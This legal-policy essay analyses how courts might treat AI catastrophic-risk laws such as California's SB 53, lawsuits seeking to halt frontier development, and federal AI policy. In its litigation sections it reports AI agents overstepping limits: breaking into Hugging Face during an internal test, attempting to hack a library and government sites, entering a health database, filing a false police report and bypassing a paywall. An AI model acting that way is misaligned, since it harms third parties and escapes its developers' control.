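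If a disclosure concerns commercial speech but does not qualify for the lenient test, judges may apply intermediate scrutiny. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary. *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) explains what evidence the state needs. Florida had banned accountants from approaching potential business clients in person because it feared that an accountant who needed work would be a lax auditor. The Supreme Court required the state to show, with more than "mere speculation or conjecture", that the harms "are real" and that the ban would "in fact alleviate them to a material degree". Florida had no studies and no anecdotes of its own.

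The Court decided *Edenfield* five weeks before *Beach*. The same justices rejected speculation about accountants but accepted it about satellite television, because only the accountants' case involved a restriction on speech.

Legislatures can still act on predictions under intermediate scrutiny. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that legislators must sometimes rely on "deductions and inferences for which complete empirical support may be unavailable". He was writing about Congress, though, and a state legislature cannot count on as much deference.

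In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. California relied on psychological studies, but the effects they found were small, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game. Justice Antonin Scalia refused to defer to the legislature's prediction of harm. Since California "bears the risk of uncertainty", he wrote, "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

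When nobody knows how large a risk is, the challenger loses under rational-basis review and the state loses under strict scrutiny. Much of the evidence on AI catastrophe leaves the size of the risk unclear, so the choice of test matters more than any single experiment.

### Rulings on compelled reports

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, has repeatedly considered what California may make companies report. Its decisions bind the federal trial courts where a company would most likely challenge SB 53.

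In August 2024 the court blocked part of a California law on children's privacy. The law required online services to write reports on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold quote the court's objection that the reports made businesses "opine on and mitigate the risk" of children seeing harmful content. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential.

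Three weeks later the Ninth Circuit ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* on a California law that required social media platforms to report to the state twice a year on how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar material. A trial judge had approved the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit found that X was likely to win, as Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta* summarises. The appeal judges thought the law made a platform "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State". They suggested that California could still require platforms to publish their existing policies.

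AEI welcomed the decision, arguing that *Zauderer* concerned lawyers misleading their clients about costs and that courts should never have applied it to reports on political speech. If judges confined *Zauderer*'s lenient test to misleading advertisements, it would do little to help California defend SB 53, which is mainly about safety.

The Ninth Circuit has also divided over warnings about products. In 2019 it let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Later panels blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. By that reasoning, a scientific dispute can make a warning "controversial" even if there is no political dispute.

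The most important ruling for SB 53 came on 9 November 2026, in a lawsuit by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups against two California climate disclosure laws. The Ninth Circuit let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It applied intermediate scrutiny and, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), relied on studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when companies had to report them.

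But the court found that the state probably could not require companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. The risk reports would have made a company answer what the judges called "a speculative and contested policy question". Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that past emissions are historical facts, while a climate-risk report requires predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and value judgements about how a company should respond.

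The decision was preliminary and one of the three judges partly dissented, so it may not last. But an appeals court has now held that a forward-looking disclosure law is probably unconstitutional, partly because its subject was speculative. The White House drafters had made roughly the same objection to SB 53 a year earlier.

### SB 53 under these rulings

SB 53 contains several different duties, and a court might uphold some of them and strike down others.

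| Duty in SB 53 | Closest Ninth Circuit precedent | What the court decided | A difference that could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | A company's own emissions | Probably valid | Some incidents require a judgement about the risk of catastrophe |
| Publish a safety framework | Platforms' existing policies | Suggested a state could require it | The company has to write a framework if it lacks one |
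| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Climate-risk reports | Probably invalid | The assessment concerns the company's own product |
| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Reports on risks to children | Probably invalid | The risks are weapons and hacking rather than content that children might see |

California's best defence is that SB 53 asks companies about their own products without dictating the answers. A cancer warning puts the government's opinion on the label, whereas SB 53 lets a developer publish an assessment concluding that its model is safe, provided the developer has carried out the assessment and is not misleading anyone. A court could treat the developer's test results as facts about a product, like a car's crash-test results.

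The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois act to federal securities law. The state makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. Public companies already have to describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports, and those descriptions contain many predictions. If courts applied strict scrutiny to every prediction the law compels, much ordinary financial regulation would be at risk of being struck down.

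California could also show that the harm is at least "potentially real". Developers themselves have said they could not rule out their models helping a novice make a weapon. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did no catastrophic damage, but the break-in showed that a developer can lose control of its models without noticing. The incident supports the duty to report a loss of control better than it supports the duty to assess biological risks, where the experimental evidence is mixed.

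A challenger would concentrate on the published risk assessments. The legislature invented the category of "catastrophic risk" and set its thresholds for deaths and property damage. A company that thinks the idea is overblown still has to discuss its product in those terms, much as X had to sort its moderation policies into the state's categories. The federal government has also helped make the subject controversial, and a challenger can cite each official statement that AI catastrophe is exaggerated as proof of the controversy.

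The challenger could add that milder measures would be enough. In the climate case, the court thought California could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates of suppliers' emissions. Many frontier developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and a government can test models itself if companies cooperate. California would have to explain why those measures are inadequate. It could point out that companies may drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders cannot estimate the risks of a model they have never seen.

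California's weakest point would be evidence that SB 53 works. Under *Edenfield*, the state has to show both that the danger is real and that its measure will reduce it. There were quantitative studies of emissions reports, but there is nothing similar yet for frontier AI frameworks, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. This lack of data would protect California in an interstate commerce case, but it would hurt the state under *Edenfield* because the state would bear the burden of proof.

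The requirements to report incidents and disclose basic facts about a model will probably survive a court challenge. The requirement to publish risk assessments is in real danger of being struck down. The requirement to submit confidential summaries may be too, since customers never see them and California would struggle to describe them as commercial speech. California's better argument is probably that the summaries resemble the private reports regulators routinely require from banks and power stations.

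Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts instead of judgements and to avoid making them adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. California could follow that advice by requiring developers to publish the results of particular tests, without having to say whether a catastrophe is likely. The law would be easier to defend in court but less informative, because a reader who learns that a model answered 70% of a set of virology questions correctly still needs someone to explain whether that is dangerous.

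As of early December 2026, no company appears to have sued over SB 53. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in July, describes the act as vulnerable to the outcome of another case but mentions no direct challenge to it.

That case is xAI's suit against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company, now SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California replies that the summaries are facts about a product and help customers compare models. The Knight First Amendment Institute also supports a relaxed test, arguing that a few large companies otherwise control what the public can learn about these systems.

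In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to AB 2013 and refused to block it. He warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later, because he could not yet tell whether the law required more than necessary. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November.

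California can defend a disclosure law about training data more easily than one about catastrophic risk, because a company knows where it got its data and does not have to predict anything. If the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny even to AB 2013, the training data law, SB 53's risk assessments would have little chance of surviving. A win for California would be weaker evidence about SB 53, because a court could approve a list of data sources and still reject a forecast. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting the state, told Transformer that he expected the judges to lean toward California.

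### The case against Colorado

xAI also sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act, in April 2026. The Act's main duty was to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A rule of that kind would normally get rational-basis review, and xAI would have been very likely to lose. It needed claims that trigger a stricter test.

JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* lists six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado was making it change its training data and instructions to suit the state's opinions. According to Insurance Journal (2026), xAI also objected to having to speak on contentious public issues.

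The claim that building a model is protected speech could have consequences well beyond Colorado. If courts accepted it, a state could not assume that a safety standard or a limit on releases would face only rational-basis review. The state would need much the same evidence for direct regulation as for a duty to disclose. A court could instead protect a developer's choice of what its chatbot says about politics but treat a safeguard against hacking as ordinary product safety.

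The Justice Department joined the case later that month, the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). Cooper, Weaver and colleagues thought this might be the start of an effort to override state AI laws through the courts (*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

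The Justice Department claimed that Colorado's law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and because it exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's central argument that a developer can prevent the "risk" of unequal outcomes only by using race, sex or religion when it builds the model.

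If a court accepted that argument, Colorado would have needed a great deal of evidence of a harm that everyone agrees exists. The Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny when a government treats people differently by race, even to correct past discrimination. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson* (1989), Richmond, Virginia, had reserved 30% of the value of its building contracts for minority-owned firms. Half the city's residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had received only 0.67% of its main construction contracts over five years. The Court still struck down the rule because the city had not compared the contracts with the number of qualified minority firms or identified discrimination in its own construction industry.

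Colorado had a good reply, because a developer can reduce an unequal outcome without treating anyone differently by race or sex. Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants who have taken time out of work, which affects more women than men, even though time out of work does not predict how well people do the job. The developer can remove that criterion for everyone. The developer would have to know the sex of the people in its test data to find the problem, but measuring a disparity is different from favouring one group. The Justice Department's argument is stronger against a developer that adjusts each group's scores until the results match.

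The dispute is also older than AI. For decades, federal employment law has restricted practices that disadvantage one group without good reason, even unintentionally (known as "disparate impact"). Justice Scalia predicted in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about fire department promotions, that "the war between disparate impact and equal protection will be waged sooner or later". A ruling against Colorado on the broadest version of the federal theory would also have put those employment rules in doubt.

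No court ruled on the federal claim. The April order paused enforcement without deciding whether Colorado's Act was constitutional, and the state replaced the Act on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued. The replacement dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of the federal claim.

In the first case it joined against a state AI law, the Justice Department attacked the law's remedy and did not argue that the harm was speculative. The law addressed discrimination, one of the best-documented harms of automated decisions.

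The replacement law is easier to defend on equal protection, because a business can obey it without considering anyone's race or sex. xAI could still challenge the required notices under the First Amendment as compelled speech. But Colorado would be defending a plainly factual statement, that a company had used software to help decide on a job or a loan, rather than the kind of climate forecasts California had to defend.

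## Lawsuits over harm that has not happened

Someone who sues an AI company to prevent a feared harm bears the burden of proof, whereas an ordinary state business regulation stands unless a challenger shows that it is irrational. A legislature can also protect the public from a danger that threatens nobody in particular, but a court settles disputes between particular parties, so a judge first asks what the danger has to do with the plaintiff.

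In autumn 2026 two sets of plaintiffs asked judges for orders to prevent an AI catastrophe. Florida's attorney general wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards, and four nonprofit groups want five developers to stop building more capable systems at all. Either order would go much further than SB 53. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers sceptical that anyone can sue over such a disaster before it happens.

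### How likely the injury must be

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. The injury can be in the future, but the Supreme Court has described the required likelihood in different ways.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad, including people the plaintiffs often spoke to. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The injury they feared would occur only if the government targeted their contacts, used this law rather than another power, got a special court's approval, succeeded in intercepting messages, and caught one that involved these plaintiffs. Some of them had paid to travel and talk in person,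 but the Court refused to count the expense because otherwise anyone could get standing by spending money to avoid a harm they feared.

An AI-assisted biological attack depends on a similar chain of events, and a plaintiff would also have to show that the attack was likely to reach them. Most such suits would fail under *Clapper*.

A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court confirmed that a "substantial risk" of harm can be enough to sue. An anti-abortion group planned to accuse politicians of supporting taxpayer-funded abortion, and feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false campaign statements. The justices unanimously found that the threat of prosecution was real enough for the group to sue. A congressman had already filed a complaint over the same accusation, and a state commission handled 20 to 80 such complaints a year, while there is no comparable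 record of AI catastrophes.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Court held that 1,853 of them could claim damages because the bureau had sent their false reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the error had stayed in the bureau's files. But the Court added that people at risk may seek an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". So someone who fears an AI disaster cannot get federal damages merely for being exposed to the risk, but might be able to get an injunction.

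Federal judges have sometimes let groups sue over very small risks. In 2006 an appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, although each member's lifetime risk of skin cancer from it was at most about 1 in 100,000. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so it could expect two to four of them to get cancer. A large membership helps much less in a lawsuit over AI catastrophe, because the disaster would probably hurt many members at once or none. If the probability of disaster is 1%, recruiting more members does not make it likely that any of them will be hurt.

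The same appeals court was stricter in 2008, when it dismissed a challenge by the consumer group Public Citizen to a federal rule on tyre-pressure monitors because the group had not shown a large enough increase in the risk of crashes. Public Citizen is now one of the four nonprofits suing the AI developers.

### What a court needs before it orders a company to stop

*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) sets the federal test for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is under way. Plaintiffs must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid later could not make up for it.

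Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar, which can injure whales, off California. A lower court had thought a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough to justify the limits. The Supreme Court required the harm to be "likely" and lifted the two restrictions the Navy was contesting.

A legislature, by contrast, can compare expected losses. By that measure, a 1% chance of losing $100 billion is over 1,000 times as serious as a 90% chance of losing $1 million. Under *Winter*, a judge could find the $1 million loss likely but not the $100 billion loss, regardless of its size.

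Proof of likely harm may not be enough either. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that the Navy itself had predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals, but the majority decided that the need for realistic training outweighed any such harm. An AI developer could make a similar argument about national security, or about medical research that a pause would delay.

### Why plaintiffs prefer state courts

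Federal standing rules do not bind state courts, and state law often lets an attorney general sue without having suffered an injury. Florida's consumer protection statute, for example, covers companies that are "likely to violate" it as well as those that already have. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026) that the state's attorney general has broad standing under its consumer laws.

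Florida's government may also find it easier to prove irreparable harm. In *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), a Florida appeals court said that judges presume such harm when the government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, the general power to protect health and safety. The attorney general still has to show that OpenAI is probably breaking the law.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop a business that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful or unfair practice. Public prosecutors can sue without showing an injury, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

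An advocacy group may meet that requirement by spending its own resources. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an Aetna policy. The court required that the work serve the association's existing mission and be separate from the lawsuit. A year later the US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view, ruling that an organisation challenging the approval of an abortion drug could not "spend its way into standing". The nonprofits therefore have a much better chance of being heard in San Francisco's state court than in a federal one.

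### Florida against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, including deceptive business practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, which means harming or endangering the community as a whole. Nearly all the harm it describes has already happened or is happening now. Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides, made teenagers dependent on it and collected young children's data without their parents' consent.

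The Florida Attorney General discusses catastrophe in only one paragraph of the 83-page complaint, arguing in the defective design claim that OpenAI released ChatGPT despite believing that it might cause human extinction. The next paragraph returns to dangers that arise "more immediately". The state asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and orders requiring OpenAI to stop misleading customers and to get parents' consent before collecting children's data. It did not specifically ask the court to halt the development of new models.

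In July, Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* that OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, where it went to Cannon. Florida had disclaimed any federal claim, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier went much further, asking for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT. By then he could cite the July break-in at Hugging Face and several later incidents. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal.

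News reports differ on what would end the ban. CBS News said it would last until a court finds the products safe, while the motion asks for "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). A judge can check whether an outside expert has approved a safeguard far more easily than whether a model is safe.

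An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards, CBS News reported. OpenAI could argue that the pause makes an emergency order unnecessary, but courts are wary of that argument when the defendant is free to restart, and OpenAI has said it intends to resume training.

In separate federal lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If Florida's courts agreed, the state would lose its two product liability claims but keep its claims about misleading advertising.

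Those advertising claims are probably the state's strongest, but they give little support to a ban on development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and no customer in Florida was using them. The state can reply that its consumer statute defines "trade or commerce" broadly, and that it had already objected in its complaint to designing a dangerous product without adequate safety tests. The court did not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

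### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents the plaintiffs.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they list five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence. A plaintiff normally proves that a practice is "unlawful" under this statute by showing that it breaks another law, and no California statute bans building a more capable model. The nonprofits could instead try to show that the practices are "unfair", in which case a judge might weigh the harm against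 the benefits.

The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and from letting AI independently conduct or direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July break-in and four other incidents. AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian health database, sent a false report to police in Philadelphia and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The plaintiffs predict harms including cyberattacks, biological weapons and the death of everyone on Earth.

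The argument from past harms to future ones has three steps: agents already break the law without human direction; developers do not understand their models well enough to prevent this; and today's models are "the least capable they will ever be", so the next failures will do more damage.

The first step is well supported, and the companies have partly conceded the second. The third is less certain, because control may improve along with capability. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious case, two newer models did severe harm much less often than the older one. The argument also does not show that a future failure would be a catastrophe rather than a more expensive break-in.

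Another problem for the plaintiffs is that none of them owned the library, the database or the servers. All five incidents involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are weak evidence for an order against Google, Meta or SpaceX.

Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and the court does not seem to have ruled since. If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, which might give the public better evidence about the risk even if no judge orders a halt.

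### Using the companies' own warnings against them

The plaintiffs in both cases quote the companies' leaders. Uthmeier says OpenAI has admitted that it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). In his motion, he wrote that the defendants had asked the government "to tie them to the mast", as Ulysses asked his sailors to do before he heard the Sirens.

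Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote a longer list of warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

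Courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements as evidence, and a judge may find it hard to dismiss a fear as fanciful when the defendant has warned of the same harm. But such warnings support some parts of the plaintiff's case much better than others.

| What the plaintiffs have to prove | How far the warnings help |
|---|---|
| The companies knew about the danger | A great deal |
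| Money could not repair the harm | A great deal, particularly Anthropic's statement about insurance |
| The harm is likely and close | Weakly, since they give no date and often no probability |
| This defendant will cause it | Weakly, since most of them concern AI in general |

Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate about the future of AI as a whole, and he did not say Anthropic's next model would cause the disaster. Altman spoke before OpenAI existed. Anthropic's statement comes from the kind of document in which companies list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The statement describes how bad an incident could be, not how likely one is.

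The warnings are more useful in Florida's deception claim, because the state does not have to prove them true. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe while its leaders believed otherwise, the contradiction is evidence that it misled them. OpenAI can reply that it did not conceal a danger that Altman discussed in public.

Using warnings this way could discourage executives from giving them, just as fear of lawsuits already discourages companies from putting product dangers in writing. A law that requires companies to publish risk assessments, as SB 53 does, would reduce that problem.

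### From a small injury to a large one

A plaintiff whom AI has already hurt does not automatically get a court order against a different or greater harm. The leading federal case is *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Police stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he passed out. He could sue for damages, but the Supreme Court would not let him seek a ban on most chokeholds because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again.

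Lyons feared a repeat of the injury he had already suffered. Hugging Face, which lost some private data, would have to argue that a data breach entitles it to an order to prevent a different harm, mass casualties. It could more easily show that another break-in was likely and ask the court to make OpenAI isolate its tests and monitor its agents. Courts try to make an injunction no broader than the proven harm requires, and a halt to all development is much broader than that.

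Some state courts have nevertheless acted before a disaster. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), an Illinois village sued a company that had buried toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine. The waste had not yet escaped, but experts testified that the ground would sink and let it out. The Illinois Supreme Court made the company close the site and remove the waste, and said that a court "does not have to wait for it to happen".

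This is a better precedent for Florida's public nuisance claim than any of the federal cases. One of the Illinois judges, Howard Ryan, argued separately that a court should require a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. A judge who followed him could act on an AI risk well below 50%. But the majority relied on its finding, after a 104-day trial, that a disaster was "highly probable". Experts on AI disagree about the probability of a catastrophe by orders of magnitude, and neither Florida nor the nonprofits have yet tested their evidence at trial.

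The incidents support Florida's request for independent safeguards more than they support the nonprofits' freeze. If the court grants Uthmeier any relief on development, it is more likely to order better containment and outside checks than to ban new models.

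## Which government should handle catastrophic risk

Opponents of state AI safety laws often argue both that catastrophic AI risk is too speculative to regulate and that it is a national problem for Congress to handle. A lawyer can use the second argument as a fallback to the first, but a government can't act on both, because it has to decide whether to leave the risk alone or deal with it. Anyone who thinks the risk is too speculative should oppose a federal safety law as well as California's SB 53, while anyone who thinks it is real but national should want Congress to replace SB 53 with a federal law that deals with it.

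In November 2025, the Trump administration's drafters called the suspicion behind SB 53 "purely speculative". Four months later, the White House argued that AI development was a matter for Congress, partly on national security grounds. Most of what the administration has done fits neither position. Officials have treated some catastrophic risks as real enough to investigate, but have usually asked companies to cooperate instead of requiring them to.

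### Federal policy on frontier risks

Before the draft order leaked, the White House had accepted that frontier models might be dangerous. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about deregulation, data centres and exports, but it also warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". It names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and recommends that the Commerce Department lead evaluations of frontier models for these dangers, working with developers and other agencies.

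The plan went further on biology. Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA, which a malicious customer could use to build a dangerous virus. The White House recommended that every institution with federal research money use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and that the government enforce this rather than rely on voluntary assurances. Nobody was known to have carried out such an attack with AI's help, so this was a compulsory precaution against a predicted harm, though it would bind laboratories rather than AI developers.

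The plan was also milder about the states than the later orders. It proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules, but not interfering with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It imposed no binding requirements on companies. A June 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, described the plan only as a call to remove onerous regulations.

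The Commerce centre that was to lead the evaluations began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden and, after two name changes, is now called CAISSI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all voluntarily given it models for security testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release. But the agreements did not provide for public disclosure of the tests, and they did not cover other frontier developers.

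In 2026 the administration became more worried about hacking. Anthropic had described its Mythos model as too dangerous to release publicly. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) recounts that this helped inspire a proposed executive order on AI safety, which Trump backed away from. He signed a revised version on 2 June. The signed order requests no more than 30 days' access to companies' new models, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

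The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

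Federal agencies must set up this scheme, but developers can choose whether to join. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. The signed order rules that out, and nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or government clearance before release.

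The tests also cover only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service notes that gaps could also open if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), expect some pressure on companies to join, because a voluntary scheme that most of an industry follows tends to become the standard for judging the rest.

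The administration has also used compulsion at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is a much heavier intervention than anything in SB 53.

Leading developers agreed to the voluntary scheme at the White House on 4 August, but officials don't plan to publish its details (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The scheme appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry US officials. A source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the conditions for covering a model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes most AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans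 for Responsible Innovation, which wants more regulation, objected that a safety rulebook does not work if only the companies can read it.

On 29 September Trump signed an order that has nothing to do with safety. It makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The same day he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that frontier developers should have:

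- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including biological, chemical and hacking risks, and stop it from breaking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

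The accord creates no legal duty, but its signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On paper, the companies promised more in the accord than SB 53 requires, including an outside audit. If a company wrote those promises into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, California could penalise it for breaking them. SB 53, which federal officials attacked in 2025, could therefore give their own accord some legal force.

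### The bills in Congress

Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws. Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have drafted something similar. Their discussion draft of June 2026 paired safety duties with a three-year ban on state rules for developing models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The ban would have displaced a new California law on AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios also reports that the draft would have given CAISSI a basis in statute and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but only to write voluntary standards.

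On 23 July the two returned with a bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists all six). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage. Its sponsors evidently don't consider that risk too speculative to regulate. The bill is considerably stricter than California's law:

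| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened |
| Outside checks | The company describes any that it uses | An audit every year; the largest developers also need an assessment at least every six months |
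| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Power to stop a model | None | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict it |

A young laboratory that has spent $2 billion of its investors' money and earned $60 million falls below the revenue threshold for SB 53's heavier duties, but the federal bill would require it to publish a framework and pay for audits. So federal rules would not necessarily be lighter for start-ups, although people who complain about a patchwork of state laws sometimes assume they would be.

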